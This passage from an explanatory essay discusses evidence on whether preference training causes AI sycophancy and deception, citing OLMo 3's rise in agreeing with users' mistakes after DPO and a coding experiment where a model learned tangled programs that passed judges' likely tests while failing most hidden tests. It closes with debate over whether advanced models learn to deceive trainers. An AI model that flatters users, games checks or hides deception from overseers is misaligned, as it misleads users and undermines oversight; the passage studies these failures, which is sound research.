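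*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OLMo 3, which agreed with users' mistakes more than twice as often after DPO. The rate stayed high through the final stage. Human judges' preference for flattery can't be the direct cause, because 125,000 of the DPO pairs involved no human judgment. In those pairs, the developers treated an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. If the larger model also agreed with users more often, DPO would have taught OLMo 3 to do the same while teaching it to write better. Training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged led to less sycophancy.

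So preference optimization can make a model more sycophantic even when nobody prefers sycophancy. Researchers once blamed RLHF for mode collapse in a model trained without it. These results are a similar reason to check what a "preference" stage contained before blaming human judges for the sycophancy.

### Preference rewards and automatic checks

OLMo 3's last stage used verifiable rewards, which can fail in their own ways. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from two simple tests rather than a model of human preferences. The trained model learned to write tangled programs that passed the few tests a judge was likely to try. One such program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the supervised model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

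When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The programming result is therefore evidence of a problem with incomplete checks, not with learning from preferences. Grading against a correct answer key doesn't reward flattery, but it may not remove flattery the model learned at an earlier stage, as OLMo 3 shows.

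Critics could still partly blame RLHF for the failures of automatic checks, because it gave developers a reason to build reinforcement learning systems for language models. This is another claim about how much RLHF sped up development, and it depends on whether developers would soon have built those systems anyway.

### More capable models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, on tasks whose correct answers the researchers knew. Those answers let them count how often people were fooled. If a model did work that no expert could check, nobody could make that count, and the developers might be fooled too.

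Optimists expect models to attempt deception long before they are good at it. People would catch the early attempts and penalize them, and the model might learn to be honest in general. Pessimists expect the model to learn only to avoid the kinds of deception that people catch. The experiment with shortened stories fits the pessimists' view and the one with full stories fits the optimists', but the model didn't understand its situation well enough in either case to plan around its judges.

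Imitation is just as untested at this level. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about very advanced imitators, and no developer has built one that relies on human demonstrations alone. Christiano considers it an open empirical question whether models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thinks existing arguments make this plausible but "definitely can’t get you to 90% rather than 50%".
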